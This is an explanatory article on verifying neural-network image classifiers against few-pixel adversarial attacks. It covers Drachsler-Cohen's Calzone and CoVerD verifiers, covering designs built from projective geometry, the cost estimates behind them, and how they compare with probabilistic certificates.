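# Dana Drachsler-Cohen's work on verifying neural networks against few-pixel attacks

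## Few-pixel attacks and why safety from them is hard to prove

Dana Drachsler-Cohen is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technion, in Israel. She leads the SAFE lab (Secure Artificial Intelligence via Formal Methods and Engineering), which she says aims to prove the safety of deep learning models mathematically. Her earlier work includes AI2 (2018), a verifier for neural networks that she wrote with Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and others. AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary software, to pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once, in simplified form, instead of trying them one by one.

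An image classifier, here always a neural network, uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each of several labels, then outputs the label with the highest score. Much of the work on few-pixel attacks uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels (784 pixels). An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier outputs a different label, although a person would still see the same digit.

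Most research defines a slight change to an image by limiting how much each pixel may change, while letting all of them change at once. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change only a handful of pixels, but by any amount, even from black to white. These changes are measured by L0 distance, the number of pixels at which two images differ. The t-ball around an image is the set of all images within L0 distance t of it.

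Few-pixel attacks still work, even against some networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack against two such networks on the whole MNIST test set. The median number of changed pixels was 16 on one network and 9, little more than one percent of the image, on the other. With no limit on the number of changed pixels, the attack succeeded on every image. The networks' training was aimed at attacks that spread small changes over the image, so the experiment did not test a defence designed for few-pixel attacks. Drachsler-Cohen's group also studies attacks. In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) found one-pixel attacks that often need a tenth as many queries to the classifier as earlier ones.

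### What a proof adds to a failed attack

A successful attack proves that a network can be fooled on a particular image, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it can't. In the σ-zero experiments, an attack from 2021 called VFGA needed a median of 57 pixels on the network where σ-zero needed 9. Testing with VFGA alone would have overstated that network's robustness sixfold, and 9 is only the lowest figure found so far. Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* that surviving today's attacks doesn't prove security, since new attacks keep breaking older defences.

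A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It tries to establish local robustness, which means that the network gives every image in a stated neighbourhood of one input the same label as that input. This includes images that no attacker has thought of. The result holds only around that one input, so each new input needs its own proof.

A verifier is sound if every case it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never reports anything as robust is sound. A sound verifier's practical usefulness therefore depends on how many robust cases it can prove, and how fast.

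GPUPoly, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, is a sound, incomplete and fast verifier that runs on graphics processors. Its input is a box, meaning a set of images in which each pixel can vary independently within its own range. For every neuron, it computes a lower and an upper limit that hold for all images in the box. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which causes no difficulty, and then usually applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPUPoly loses precision at the ReLU because it replaces the function's bent line with a region between straight lines. For example, if the limits on the sum are −1 and 3, the region reaches up to 0.75 at a sum of 0, where the true output is 0. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer. If the final limits still guarantee that the correct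 label scores highest, the network is robust on the whole box. If they don't, the network may misclassify an image in the box or the approximation may be too loose, and GPUPoly's result doesn't show which.

In exchange, verification is fast. Müller and colleagues proved robustness for a network of a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. They also made the limits wide enough to absorb the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, because researchers had already fooled verifiers that ignored rounding.

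A MILP verifier represents each ReLU exactly. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input could be either positive or negative, gets one of these variables as a switch between its two straight pieces. A solver then searches for an image in the neighbourhood that changes the label. If it finds one, that image is an adversarial example, and if it completes the search without finding one, none exists. This method is both sound and complete, but it can be very slow. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ settings of the switches, though a good solver rules out most of them early. The proof also depends on the solver, so Deng, He and colleagues (2026) state the soundness and completeness theorems for *FocusBranch*, a recent few-pixel verifier,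 on the condition that the MILP solver is itself sound and complete.

### Counting the pixel sets

The number of images in a t-ball does not explain the difficulty, because a verifier can analyse a huge number of images at once if they form a single box. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a colour image can stay the same or move up or down by one step of 1/255, the neighbourhood contains 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. That neighbourhood is still a single box, so one call to GPUPoly covers it.

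The t-ball is harder to verify because it is not convex, and the fast verifiers work by passing convex sets, such as boxes, through the network. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Suppose t is 1 and the original image is black. One image in the ball has only pixel A turned white, and another has only pixel B turned white. The image halfway between them has both pixels grey, so it differs from the original in two places and lies outside the ball.

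Why not draw one box around the whole ball and verify that? Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, explain what goes wrong. For each pixel, the ball contains images in which that pixel has any value you like, because the attacker might have picked it. A box around the ball must therefore allow every pixel its full range. But a box treats pixels independently, so it allows all of them their full range at the same time, and that makes it the set of all possible images, with every 3 and every 7 among them. No useful classifier gives all of those the same label. The attempt fails however robust the network is near the original image, and it fails at t = 1 just as it does at t = 6. (The convex hull of the ball, the tightest convex set around it, is far smaller.)

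What does work is cutting the ball into boxes. Pick a set of t pixels, let them take any allowed values, and hold every other pixel at its original value. The chosen set is a block, and the images one gets this way are its box neighbourhood. Every image in the t-ball lies in the box neighbourhood of some block of t pixels. That goes for images with fewer than t changes as well, since a pixel in the block is free to keep its old value. So the t-ball is exactly the union of these boxes, and the network is robust on the ball if and only if it is robust on each of them. With v pixels in the image, the number of boxes is the number of ways to choose t pixels out of v:

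C(v, t) = v! / (t! · (v − t)!)

To turn this into time one needs the price of a call. Suppose it is 16 milliseconds, a little under half of what GPUPoly took for the network of a million neurons. One processor checking one MNIST image would then need:

| Pixels changed (t) | Blocks to check, C(784, t) | Time at 16 ms per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 13 seconds |
| 2 | about 307,000 | 82 minutes |
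| 3 | about 80 million | 15 days |
| 4 | about 1.6·10¹⁰ | 8 years |
| 5 | about 2.4·10¹² | 1,200 years |
| 6 | about 3.2·10¹⁴ | 160,000 years |

The row for four pixels has 15.6 billion blocks, which at 0.016 seconds each take 250 million seconds, or just under eight years. The calls don't depend on one another, so a hundred processors could finish in about a month. At five pixels, the same hundred processors would need twelve years, again for one image. Going from t to t + 1 pixels multiplies the number of blocks by (v − t)/(t + 1), which is 156 for the step from four to five, and no plausible amount of added hardware can keep up with that growth for long.

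The problem is worse for larger images. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for photographs, has 50,176 pixels, which already form 1.26 billion pairs.

The table shows the work needed to prove that a network is robust. If the network is not robust, the work ends as soon as one adversarial image is found, perhaps on the first block. The table also covers only the case where GPUPoly succeeds on every box. GPUPoly can fail on a box even when the network is robust there, and each failure would leave a box for the slow exact solver.

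### Certificates that need a special classifier

Some methods guarantee robustness to more than six changed pixels and never go near this count. They manage it by changing the classifier.

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation is one of them. They train a network to classify images from which most pixels are missing. To label a new image, they draw thousands of random selections of 45 pixels out of the 784, blank out everything else, run the network on each result and take the most common answer. Now let an attacker alter 8 pixels. The alteration can only affect a vote whose selection happens to include at least one of the 8, and the probability of that is

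Δ = 1 − C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) ≈ 0.38.

No label's share of the vote can therefore move by more than 38 percentage points, so a label with over 88 percent of the vote keeps its majority whichever 8 pixels the attacker picks and however he changes them. This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals. But the true share is an average over all possible selections, which a finite number of draws can only estimate, so the certificate is only probabilistic. In the main experiments it holds with a probability of at least 95 percent. More draws can reduce the chance of error but never remove it. On MNIST, the median certificate was 8 pixels, with 96.7 percent of the images labelled correctly.

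*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023; published at AAAI 2024) removes the element of chance. Its method, feature partition aggregation, divides the pixels among many small networks so that each pixel goes to only one network, and the networks vote on the label. For MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 60 networks with about 13 pixels each. One altered pixel can change at most one vote, so if a label leads by 40 votes to 15, twelve altered pixels can at worst reduce the lead to 28 against 27, and the label still wins. The guarantee is deterministic because nothing is random after training, and it also covers an attacker who tampered with the same pixels in the training data. With a more elaborate two-round vote, the median guarantee on MNIST reached 12 pixels at 87.2 percent accuracy, or 10 pixels at 96.1 percent.

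These numbers are attractive for someone who is free to choose the classifier, and a partition certificate takes about three milliseconds to compute. But the protected classifiers are less accurate than an ordinary unprotected network, which labelled 99.1 percent of MNIST correctly in Levine and Feizi's comparison. Both guarantees also apply only to the vote, so they don't help someone who has already trained a normal network, wants to keep it, and wants to know whether changing four pixels can alter its answer on a particular image.

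Drachsler-Cohen's group sought a deterministic answer for a fixed network, without modifying it. In *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) presented Calzone, to their knowledge the first sound and complete verifier for L0 attacks. It uses covering designs to check many blocks of t pixels in one call. A MILP baseline they tried for comparison failed to scale at three pixels.

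## Calzone: proving many pixel sets at once

Calzone proves robustness for many small pixel sets at once by verifying a larger set that contains them. Suppose GPUPoly proves that a network keeps its label whatever values 50 particular pixels take. That proof covers every image an attacker can produce by changing only four of those pixels, so it rules out attacks on all C(50, 4) = 230,300 choices of four pixels from the 50. In general, one successful call on a block of k pixels proves robustness for all C(k, t) of its t-pixel subsets.

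The possible saving is easy to estimate. Every set of four pixels in an MNIST image has to lie inside some block, and a block of k pixels contains C(k, 4) such sets, so a proof needs at least C(784, 4) / C(k, 4) blocks. With the price of 16 milliseconds per call assumed earlier, one processor would need:

| Block size (k) | Sets of four pixels in a block | Fewest possible blocks | Time at 16 ms per block |
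|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 15.6 billion | 8 years |
| 10 | 210 | 74 million | 14 days |
| 20 | 4,845 | 3.2 million | 14 hours |
| 50 | 230,300 | 68,000 | 18 minutes |
| 99 | 3.8 million | 4,150 | 66 seconds |

These times are too low, for two reasons. Blocks that together contain every set of four pixels nearly always overlap, so the real number of blocks is higher. GPUPoly also often fails on large blocks.

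### Covering designs

A covering design is a collection of blocks, each containing k elements from a set of v elements, such that any t elements appear together in at least one block. Mathematicians had studied covering designs for decades before anyone applied them to neural networks.

Take a toy image with seven pixels and an attacker who may change two of them. There are 21 pairs of pixels. The Fano plane, a small geometry with seven points and seven lines, has exactly one line through any two points. If the points are pixels, the lines are these seven blocks:

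{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Pixels 2 and 5, for instance, appear together only in {2, 5, 7}. Each of the seven blocks contains three pairs, which makes 21 in total, so the design contains every pair exactly once. Verifying the blocks instead of the individual pairs can therefore reduce the number of calls to GPUPoly from 21 to seven.

Suppose that GPUPoly proves six of the blocks and fails on {2, 4, 6}. Changing two of these pixels may be enough to fool the network. Or fooling it may require changing all three, which this attacker can't do, or GPUPoly's limits may be too loose. Calzone therefore refines the block into {2, 4}, {2, 6} and {4, 6} and calls GPUPoly on each. If all three succeed, the proof is finished after 10 calls instead of 21. Every further failed block would add three calls. With four failures the total is 19, and with five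 it is 22, which is more than checking all the pairs directly.

### Why the final answer is correct

According to Deng and colleagues, when a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and repeats this for any that fail, down to blocks of exactly t pixels. If GPUPoly fails on one of these, Calzone passes it to a MILP verifier. Any adversarial image the verifier finds differs from the original in at most t pixels, so it proves that the network is not robust to t-pixel attacks on that image.

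Calling the exact solver on the larger blocks would make little sense. With 50 pixels free, the solver might find an adversarial image with 30 changed pixels, which would not show whether an attacker limited to four could succeed. Larger boxes also tend to leave more ReLUs undecided, which slows the solver.

The method is sound because it checks every image in the t-ball. Any such image differs from the original in at most t pixels, and adding arbitrary pixels to these as needed gives a set T of exactly t pixels. Some block of the initial covering contains T. If GPUPoly proves that block, the image has the right label. If GPUPoly fails, the refinement covers every t-pixel subset of the block, so one of the smaller blocks contains T. The blocks shrink at every step, so eventually either GPUPoly proves a block that contains T, or the block is T itself and the MILP verifier decides it.

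Completeness follows from the same argument, because there are finitely many blocks and every branch ends in a decision. Completeness does not limit the running time, however. In the worst case, GPUPoly fails on every block and the MILP verifier must check every set of t pixels.

### Choosing the block sizes

Large blocks cover more sets but fail more often. Each additional free pixel widens the range of values that can reach the first layer of neurons, and GPUPoly's approximations become looser from that layer on. Large blocks can also fail because the network really isn't robust on them. In the attacks by Cinà and colleagues, changing 9 or 16 well-chosen pixels was typically enough to cause a misclassification, so a box with 99 free pixels may well contain a misclassified image that no four-pixel attacker could produce.

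Trying the largest blocks first can increase the number of calls Calzone makes, because its coverings overlap. With perfect coverings, it would be worthwhile even if only one in ten large blocks succeeded, since the table's 4,150 calls on 99-pixel blocks are negligible beside the 3.2 million on 20-pixel blocks. But suppose each covering contains every set of four pixels 1.5 times on average. Going straight to 20-pixel blocks then takes 1.5 times the minimum number of calls. If Calzone starts with 99-pixel blocks and all of them fail, the overlaps multiply, and the 20-pixel stage takes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the minimum. Starting with 99-pixel blocks therefore saves calls only if fewer than about two thirds of them fail.

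The best sizes therefore depend on how often GPUPoly fails for a given network and image. Nobody can know this beforehand, so Calzone measures it. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), the paper on Calzone's successor CoVerD, Calzone draws 400 blocks of each size up to 99, runs GPUPoly on them, and records the success rate and average time. For t = 4 this comes to 38,400 calls, or about ten minutes on one processor at 16 milliseconds each.

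Calzone then picks the sizes by dynamic programming, a technique that solves the smallest cases first and builds the larger ones from them. Let R(k) be the expected time to deal with a failed block of k pixels. In its simplest form, the calculation is

R(k) = min over k′ of |C(k, k′, t)| · ( a(k′) + f(k′) · R(k′) ), with t ≤ k′ < k.

Here |C(k, k′, t)| is the number of k′-pixel blocks in the covering of the failed block, a(k′) is the average time of a GPUPoly call on a block of that size, and f(k′) is the share of such calls that fail. R(t) is the average time of a MILP call. The program starts from R(t), works up through larger block sizes, and then applies the formula to the whole image, which it treats as one failed block of v pixels. Deng and colleagues likewise write that Calzone minimises the expected verification time using success rates and running times from sampled blocks.

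For the toy image, suppose every call takes 16 milliseconds, one three-pixel block in seven fails, and every pair succeeds. Then R(3) = 3 × 16 = 48 milliseconds. Starting with three-pixel blocks takes 7 × (16 + 48/7) = 160 milliseconds, the time of 10 calls. Starting with pairs takes 21 × 16 = 336 milliseconds, so the program picks the three-pixel blocks.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it uses the failure rate of randomly drawn blocks. A block inside a failed block is more likely than average to contain the pixels that caused the failure. If GPUPoly fails on 20 percent of 50-pixel blocks and 2 percent of 20-pixel blocks, the failure rate among 20-pixel blocks inside a failed 50-pixel block is closer to 2/20, or 10 percent. This assumes that when GPUPoly fails on a block, it also fails on any larger block containing it, which is usually true. The measured failure rates are also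 imprecise. Even if none of the 400 sampled blocks fails, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75 percent.

A bad estimate does not affect the proof. It leads to a bad choice of block sizes, which slows verification, but the blocks still cover every set of t pixels. In Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, by contrast, the certificate itself depends on the random draws.

A weakness of the plan is that it depends only on block size. Deng and colleagues point out that Calzone fixes the refinement size for each block size in advance. It therefore refines a failed block that is mostly blank background the same way as a block of the same size that runs through the middle of the digit.

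### Results for up to five pixels

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen tested Calzone on several datasets and networks, with t up to 5. It typically finished within a few minutes, though the hardest cases, including some at t = 5, took a few hours. The MILP baseline did not scale even to t = 3.

A few hours is plausible. For five pixels, blocks of 50 would require at least 1.15 million calls. At 16 milliseconds per call, that many calls would take one processor about five hours, instead of 1,200 years.

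Larger blocks also slow the growth from one t to the next. With blocks of fixed size k, the minimum number of blocks grows by a factor of (v − t)/(k − t) when the attacker gets one more pixel. For k = 50, going from four pixels to five multiplies the work by 17, compared with 156 when checking the sets individually. The growth is still exponential, though. At six pixels, blocks of this size would need at least 20 million calls, or almost four days, even if GPUPoly never failed. Calzone's actual coverings are larger than these minimums, and CoVerD gets much of its advantage from using smaller coverings.

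### Rounding errors in the exact step

The soundness argument assumes that GPUPoly and the MILP verifier compute exactly, but both use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. The slides for GPUPoly, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, give an example. The usual 32-bit format can store 1 and 2⁻²⁴ but not their sum, so (2⁻²⁴ + 1) − 1 comes out as 0, while 2⁻²⁴ + (1 − 1) comes out as 2⁻²⁴. GPUPoly widens its limits to cover such errors.

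MILP solvers generally offer no such protection. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) argue that tools which round safely are incomplete, and that adding a MILP solver to make them complete may remove their floating-point soundness. Calzone combines such a tool with a MILP solver.

Tsao and Talbot tested Gurobi, a leading commercial MILP solver, on a system of six equations with sines and cosines. They compared its answer with that of IBEX, a solver that encloses each true solution between guaranteed limits. For three of the six unknowns, Gurobi's value lay outside the limits, by between 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ and just over 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These errors are tiny, and the equations are neither linear nor taken from a neural network, so the result is weak evidence against Calzone.

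Their other experiment comes closer. They ran several verifiers on nine test cases, each using a very small network with one hidden layer, and switched off the attacks that many verifiers try before attempting a proof. αβ-CROWN gave false proofs of safety for two cases where adversarial inputs existed, and so did the GPU version of PyRAT, another verifier. αβ-CROWN made its mistakes using its own search method, not a MILP solver. NeuralSAT, which does rely on a MILP solver, got eight cases right and crashed on the ninth.

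The dangerous error for Calzone is the MILP solver reporting that no adversarial image exists when one does. If the solver instead reports a false adversarial image, anyone can catch the error by running the network on that image and checking the label. Rounding does not threaten the result if GPUPoly proves every block, but if some blocks went to the MILP verifier, the result is only as reliable as the solver's arithmetic. A user could tell which kind of proof they have from a log of the blocks sent to the MILP verifier.

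### An earlier attempt at guaranteed bounds

Shapira and colleagues hedged their claim that Calzone was the first verifier of its kind. Shapira (2025) repeated the claim without the hedge in a master's seminar at the Technion, *Proving the Robustness of Neural Networks to Changes in Individual Pixels* (title translated from Hebrew). A paper from five years before Calzone is the obvious challenge to this claim.

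In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) looked for the largest t for which a network is robust on the t-ball around an image. Any adversarial image gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, they went through every set of t pixels and ran the network on a grid of values for those pixels. With ten values per pixel, a set of three pixels needs 1,000 images, which a graphics processor can handle in large batches. They reached t = 3 on MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, which have 1.2 million sets of three pixels, and t = 2 on full-size images. On the shrunken images, the largest safe t averaged 2.1, so changing three or four well-chosen pixels was usually enough to fool the network.

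A grid leaves gaps, and an adversarial image could lie in one of them. Ruan and colleagues address this with a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the network's outputs never change by more than K times the change in its input. If neighbouring grid values are ε apart, every possible image has a grid image within ε/2 of it at each pixel, so the lowest confidence on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most K times that distance. This would give a proof if one knew K and checked that the correct label leads by more than the possible error. Their procedure skips that check and raises the lower bound to t whenever the worst image on the grid still has the right label.

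Another problem is that the procedure takes the worst image to be the one on which the correct label loses the most confidence. With three or more labels, the network may classify that image correctly but misclassify another. For example, the correct label might have a confidence of 0.40 on one image, against 0.35 and 0.25 for two other labels, so the network classifies it correctly. On another image, the correct label might have 0.45 and a rival 0.55, so the network misclassifies it. The procedure checks only the first image and therefore raises the bound. The lower bounds are useful estimates, but they aren't sound in the sense that Calzone's proofs are, so they don't undermine Calzone's claim to be first.

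Ruan and colleagues also state that computing the largest safe t is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof shows only that grid search is slow, because it needs about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ images for n pixels. This doesn't establish that the problem is NP-hard, since a problem can have both slow and fast methods, as sorting a list does when trying every possible order is one of the slow ones.

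The statement is still true for ReLU networks, for a simpler reason. When t equals the number of pixels, the t-ball is the set of all images, which is one box. A fast way to compute the largest safe t would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a network gives every image in that box the same label, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard even on a single box. But this hardness concerns an attacker who can change any number of pixels. If t stays at 5, the number of pixel sets grows only as the fifth power of the image size. This growth is considered manageable in complexity theory, but there are still far too many sets to check one by one.

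## CoVerD: smaller coverings from projective geometry

Calzone often ran past a five-hour limit when the attacker could change five pixels, mainly because its first covering, which spans all 784 pixels of the image, had so many blocks. Each surplus block in that covering may fail and need refining. The refinements split up only a few dozen pixels at a time, so they need only small coverings. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen wrote with two colleagues, presents CoVerD, a verifier that keeps most of Calzone but replaces the first covering.

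Nobody knows the exact minimum number of blocks for coverings of this size, so the room for improvement is usually judged against the Schönheim bound, a lower limit on the number of blocks in any covering with equal-sized blocks. Gordon and Stinson note in *Coverings* that most other results of this kind concern individual cases.

The bound comes from looking at one pixel at a time. Take the blocks that contain a given pixel and remove that pixel from them. What remains are blocks of k − 1 pixels, and these must cover every set of t − 1 pixels among the other v − 1. So if such a covering needs at least L(v − 1, k − 1, t − 1) blocks, every pixel lies in at least that many. Adding this up over v pixels counts each block k times, which gives

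L(v, k, t) = ⌈ (v / k) · L(v − 1, k − 1, t − 1) ⌉, starting from L(v, k, 1) = ⌈ v / k ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the Fano plane, with seven pixels, blocks of three and t = 2, the bound is ⌈7/3 × 3⌉ = 7, so its seven blocks are the fewest possible. For 784 pixels, blocks of 35 and t = 4, the steps give 25, 593, 13,657 and finally 305,917 blocks.

Calzone's coverings averaged 4.04 times the Schönheim bound for t = 4 and 8.44 times for t = 5. Its developers had taken good coverings from online tables and extended them to 784 pixels with general-purpose methods.

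### Why geometry gives small coverings

The Fano plane is the smallest example of a projective geometry. Its blocks can be computed by writing the pixel numbers 1 to 7 in binary, from 001 to 111. Each block consists of the pixels whose digits satisfy one linear equation modulo 2. For example, pixels 2, 4 and 6 (010, 100 and 110) form a block because their last digit is 0, and pixels 1, 6 and 7 (001, 110 and 111) form another because their first two digits add up to 0 modulo 2. Any two pixels satisfy exactly one such equation together, so every pair lies in exactly one block.

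Larger geometries replace the 2 with another prime q and the three digits with m + 1 digits. Powers of primes also work, but their arithmetic is more complicated, and CoVerD skips them because they are too slow to compute with. A point is a list of m + 1 digits that aren't all 0, and lists that are multiples of each other count as the same point. The blocks are flats, which generalise lines and planes. Two points determine a line, three determine a plane, and t points in general position determine exactly one flat of dimension t − 1. The coverings are small because almost every set of t points lies in only one block. The exceptions are sets such as three points on one line, which many planes contain. Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995) state in *New constructions for covering designs* that when the flats have one dimension less than the whole space, no covering with the same parameters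 has fewer blocks.

The drawback is that the number of points v′ and the block size k′ can't be chosen freely:

v′ = (q^(m+1) − 1) / (q − 1) and k′ = (q^t − 1) / (q − 1).

No geometry has 784 points. For t = 4, the nearest has 781, with q = 5 and m = 4, and its blocks have 156 points each, a fifth of the image. GPUPoly is unlikely to prove robustness for a box with that many free pixels. The blocks may be too large even when a geometry matches the image size exactly. With 364 pixels and t = 5, the only geometry that fits has blocks of 121 pixels, a third of the image.

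### Cutting a large covering down to an image

Gordon and colleagues got around this in 1995 by starting from a geometry with too many points, picking as many at random as they needed, and deleting the others from every block. The shortened blocks still cover every set of t remaining points, because some block of the large covering contained that set and the deletion removed only points outside it. But the blocks now had different sizes, and a covering design requires equal ones, so Gordon and colleagues padded the short blocks with arbitrary points and split the long ones into several blocks of the right size.

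CoVerD leaves out the padding and splitting because verification doesn't require blocks of equal size. Padding would free extra pixels unnecessarily and make GPUPoly more likely to fail, while splitting would add blocks before GPUPoly had been run on the long ones. If GPUPoly fails on a long block, the usual refinement can then split it into blocks of the size that the dynamic programming selects. The Technion group calls this collection of unequal blocks a covering verification design, or CVD.

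Suppose an image has only four pixels and t is 2. Keeping the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the Fano plane turns its seven blocks into

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {1}, {2, 4}, {2}, {3, 4}, {3}

The blocks cover all six pairs. The three single pixels cover no pair, so the verifier can ignore them and call GPUPoly four times instead of six. The random choice matters a great deal in an example this small. Keeping 4, 5, 6 and 7 instead gives one empty block and six pairs, which saves no calls.

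In both versions, the block sizes add up to 12, so their mean is 12/7, and their variance is 24/49. The CoVerD paper proves that the mean and variance depend on v, v′ and k′, but not on which points one keeps.

The mean follows from counting the same thing twice. Let the geometry have b blocks, with every point in r of them. Counting the places in all blocks gives b·k′, and counting them point by point gives r·v′, so r = b·k′/v′. Keeping v points leaves v·r filled places, spread over b blocks. The mean size is therefore

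μ = v·r / b = v·k′ / v′.

For the variance one also needs the sum of the squared block sizes. Squaring the size of a block counts the ordered pairs of points in it, including each point paired with itself. Any two points of the geometry share the same number of blocks, λ, so the sum of squares is r·v + λ·v·(v − 1) whichever points one keeps. Working this out gives

σ² = μ · (1 + (v − 1)(k′ − 1)/(v′ − 1) − μ),

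and σ² is never larger than μ. A CVD with a mean size of 34 thus has a standard deviation of less than 6, which keeps very large blocks rare.

### Fewer blocks than the lower bound

On average, the number of blocks in a CVD for 784 pixels is 0.92 times the Schönheim bound for t = 4 and 0.85 times the bound for t = 5. CVDs can go below this lower bound because it applies to blocks of equal size, and a CVD's blocks are unequal.

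Unequal block sizes help because the number of sets a block covers grows much faster than its size. Two blocks of 34 pixels together contain 92,752 sets of four pixels, while a block of 28 and a block of 40, which have the same total size, contain 111,865.

One CVD for t = 4 comes from the geometry with q = 23 and m = 4, which has 292,561 points and equally many blocks of 12,720 points. Restricting the geometry to 784 pixels gives blocks with a mean size of 34.09. The CVD has 292,561 blocks, while a covering with blocks of exactly 34 pixels would need at least C(784, 4) / C(34, 4), or about 337,000, even if no four pixels were covered twice. For its comparison, the paper rounds the mean up to 35. The Schönheim bound for that block size is the 305,917 calculated above, so the number of blocks in this CVD is 0.96 of the bound.

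It also has very little redundancy. Four random points of this geometry lie in a common plane about once in 530 cases, and then 24 blocks contain them instead of one. On average, about 1.04 blocks contain each set of four pixels.

Block counts alone somewhat overstate the advantage of the CVDs, though. GPUPoly fails most often on the large blocks that cover so many sets, so a CVD with 8 percent fewer blocks than the bound doesn't necessarily take 8 percent less work than an ideal covering with equal blocks.

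### Choosing a covering without building it

There are many geometries to choose from, and the best one depends on the network and the image. CoVerD compares them by predicting the running time for each, using the number of blocks of each size rather than the blocks themselves, because building them all would take far too much time and memory.

The total number of blocks has a known formula, as do the mean and variance. For the rest, CoVerD assumes that the sizes follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that mean and variance. Nobody has proved this. It is an observation about the coverings that the group built, and it holds better when the blocks are large and numerous. If N(k) is the estimated number of blocks of size k, the predicted time is

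T = Σ N(k) · ( a(k) + f(k) · R(k) ), summed over block sizes k from t to 200,

where a(k), f(k) and R(k) are the call time, failure rate and refinement time from Calzone's formula. CoVerD samples blocks of up to 200 pixels instead of 99, because a CVD can contain larger blocks. Most of these very large blocks fail, so once ten sizes have had no success at all, it cuts the number of samples per size from 400 to 24. It also rejects any candidate likely to contain blocks of more than 200 pixels. As with Calzone's estimates, a poor fit to the bell curve can cost time but can't affect the proof.

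CoVerD constructs the covering only after choosing it, and does so one block at a time. With q = 23, m = 4 and t = 4, a block is the set of points that satisfy a single equation in five unknowns modulo 23. CoVerD tests the 784 points that represent pixels and passes those that satisfy the equation to GPUPoly, without listing all 12,720 points in the block. Each graphics processor works through its own share of the equations.

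CoVerD needs far less memory than storing the full geometry would. One experiment with t = 5 used a geometry with 1,508,598 blocks of 88,741 points. Storing these would take 124 gigabytes at one byte per number, but one byte can distinguish only 256 points, so a usable list would take about three times that. After the cut, the blocks average 46 pixels, or about 70 million numbers in total. Calzone stored its coverings in a database, which limited each to ten million blocks and required new ones for every image size. CoVerD uses a database only for refinements.

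### One image from start to finish

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* follows CoVerD through one MNIST image with t = 4. The network is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer before. CoVerD compared 50 candidate coverings, including these two:

| | q = 23, m = 4 | q = 19, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
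| Mean block size | 34.1 | 41.3 |
| GPUPoly's success rate near the mean size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Predicted analysis time | 21.20 minutes | 27.92 minutes |

The covering with larger blocks would take longer overall, even though it has fewer than half as many blocks. A call took about 16 or 17 milliseconds at either block size, so eight processors would need roughly five minutes to try all the larger blocks once and ten minutes to try the smaller ones. But a third of the typical larger blocks would fail, and refining the failures would take another 23 minutes, compared with 11 for the smaller blocks.

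CoVerD chose q = 23. Planning took 63.5 seconds, presumably mostly for sampling, and the analysis took 23.49 minutes, 10.8 percent longer than predicted. This is consistent with CoVerD's continued use of Calzone's formula for refinements, since that formula underestimates analysis time.

The run needed 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, 44 percent of them for the first covering and the rest for refinements. When GPUPoly failed to verify a block of 34 pixels, for instance, CoVerD replaced it with a set of 28-pixel blocks. The blocks passed to GPUPoly ranged from 8 to 62 pixels. No block had to be reduced to four pixels, so CoVerD never called the MILP verifier, and the possible rounding errors of an exact solver don't affect this proof.

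Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen say that the running time falls roughly in proportion to the number of graphics processors. A single processor would therefore have needed about three hours, compared with eight years to check every set of four pixels separately.

### Speed-ups, and where Calzone stays faster

The group tested CoVerD with the same networks, images and time limits as Calzone. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels). Both verifiers ran GPUPoly on eight A100 processors, and the hardest cases had a limit of five hours per image.

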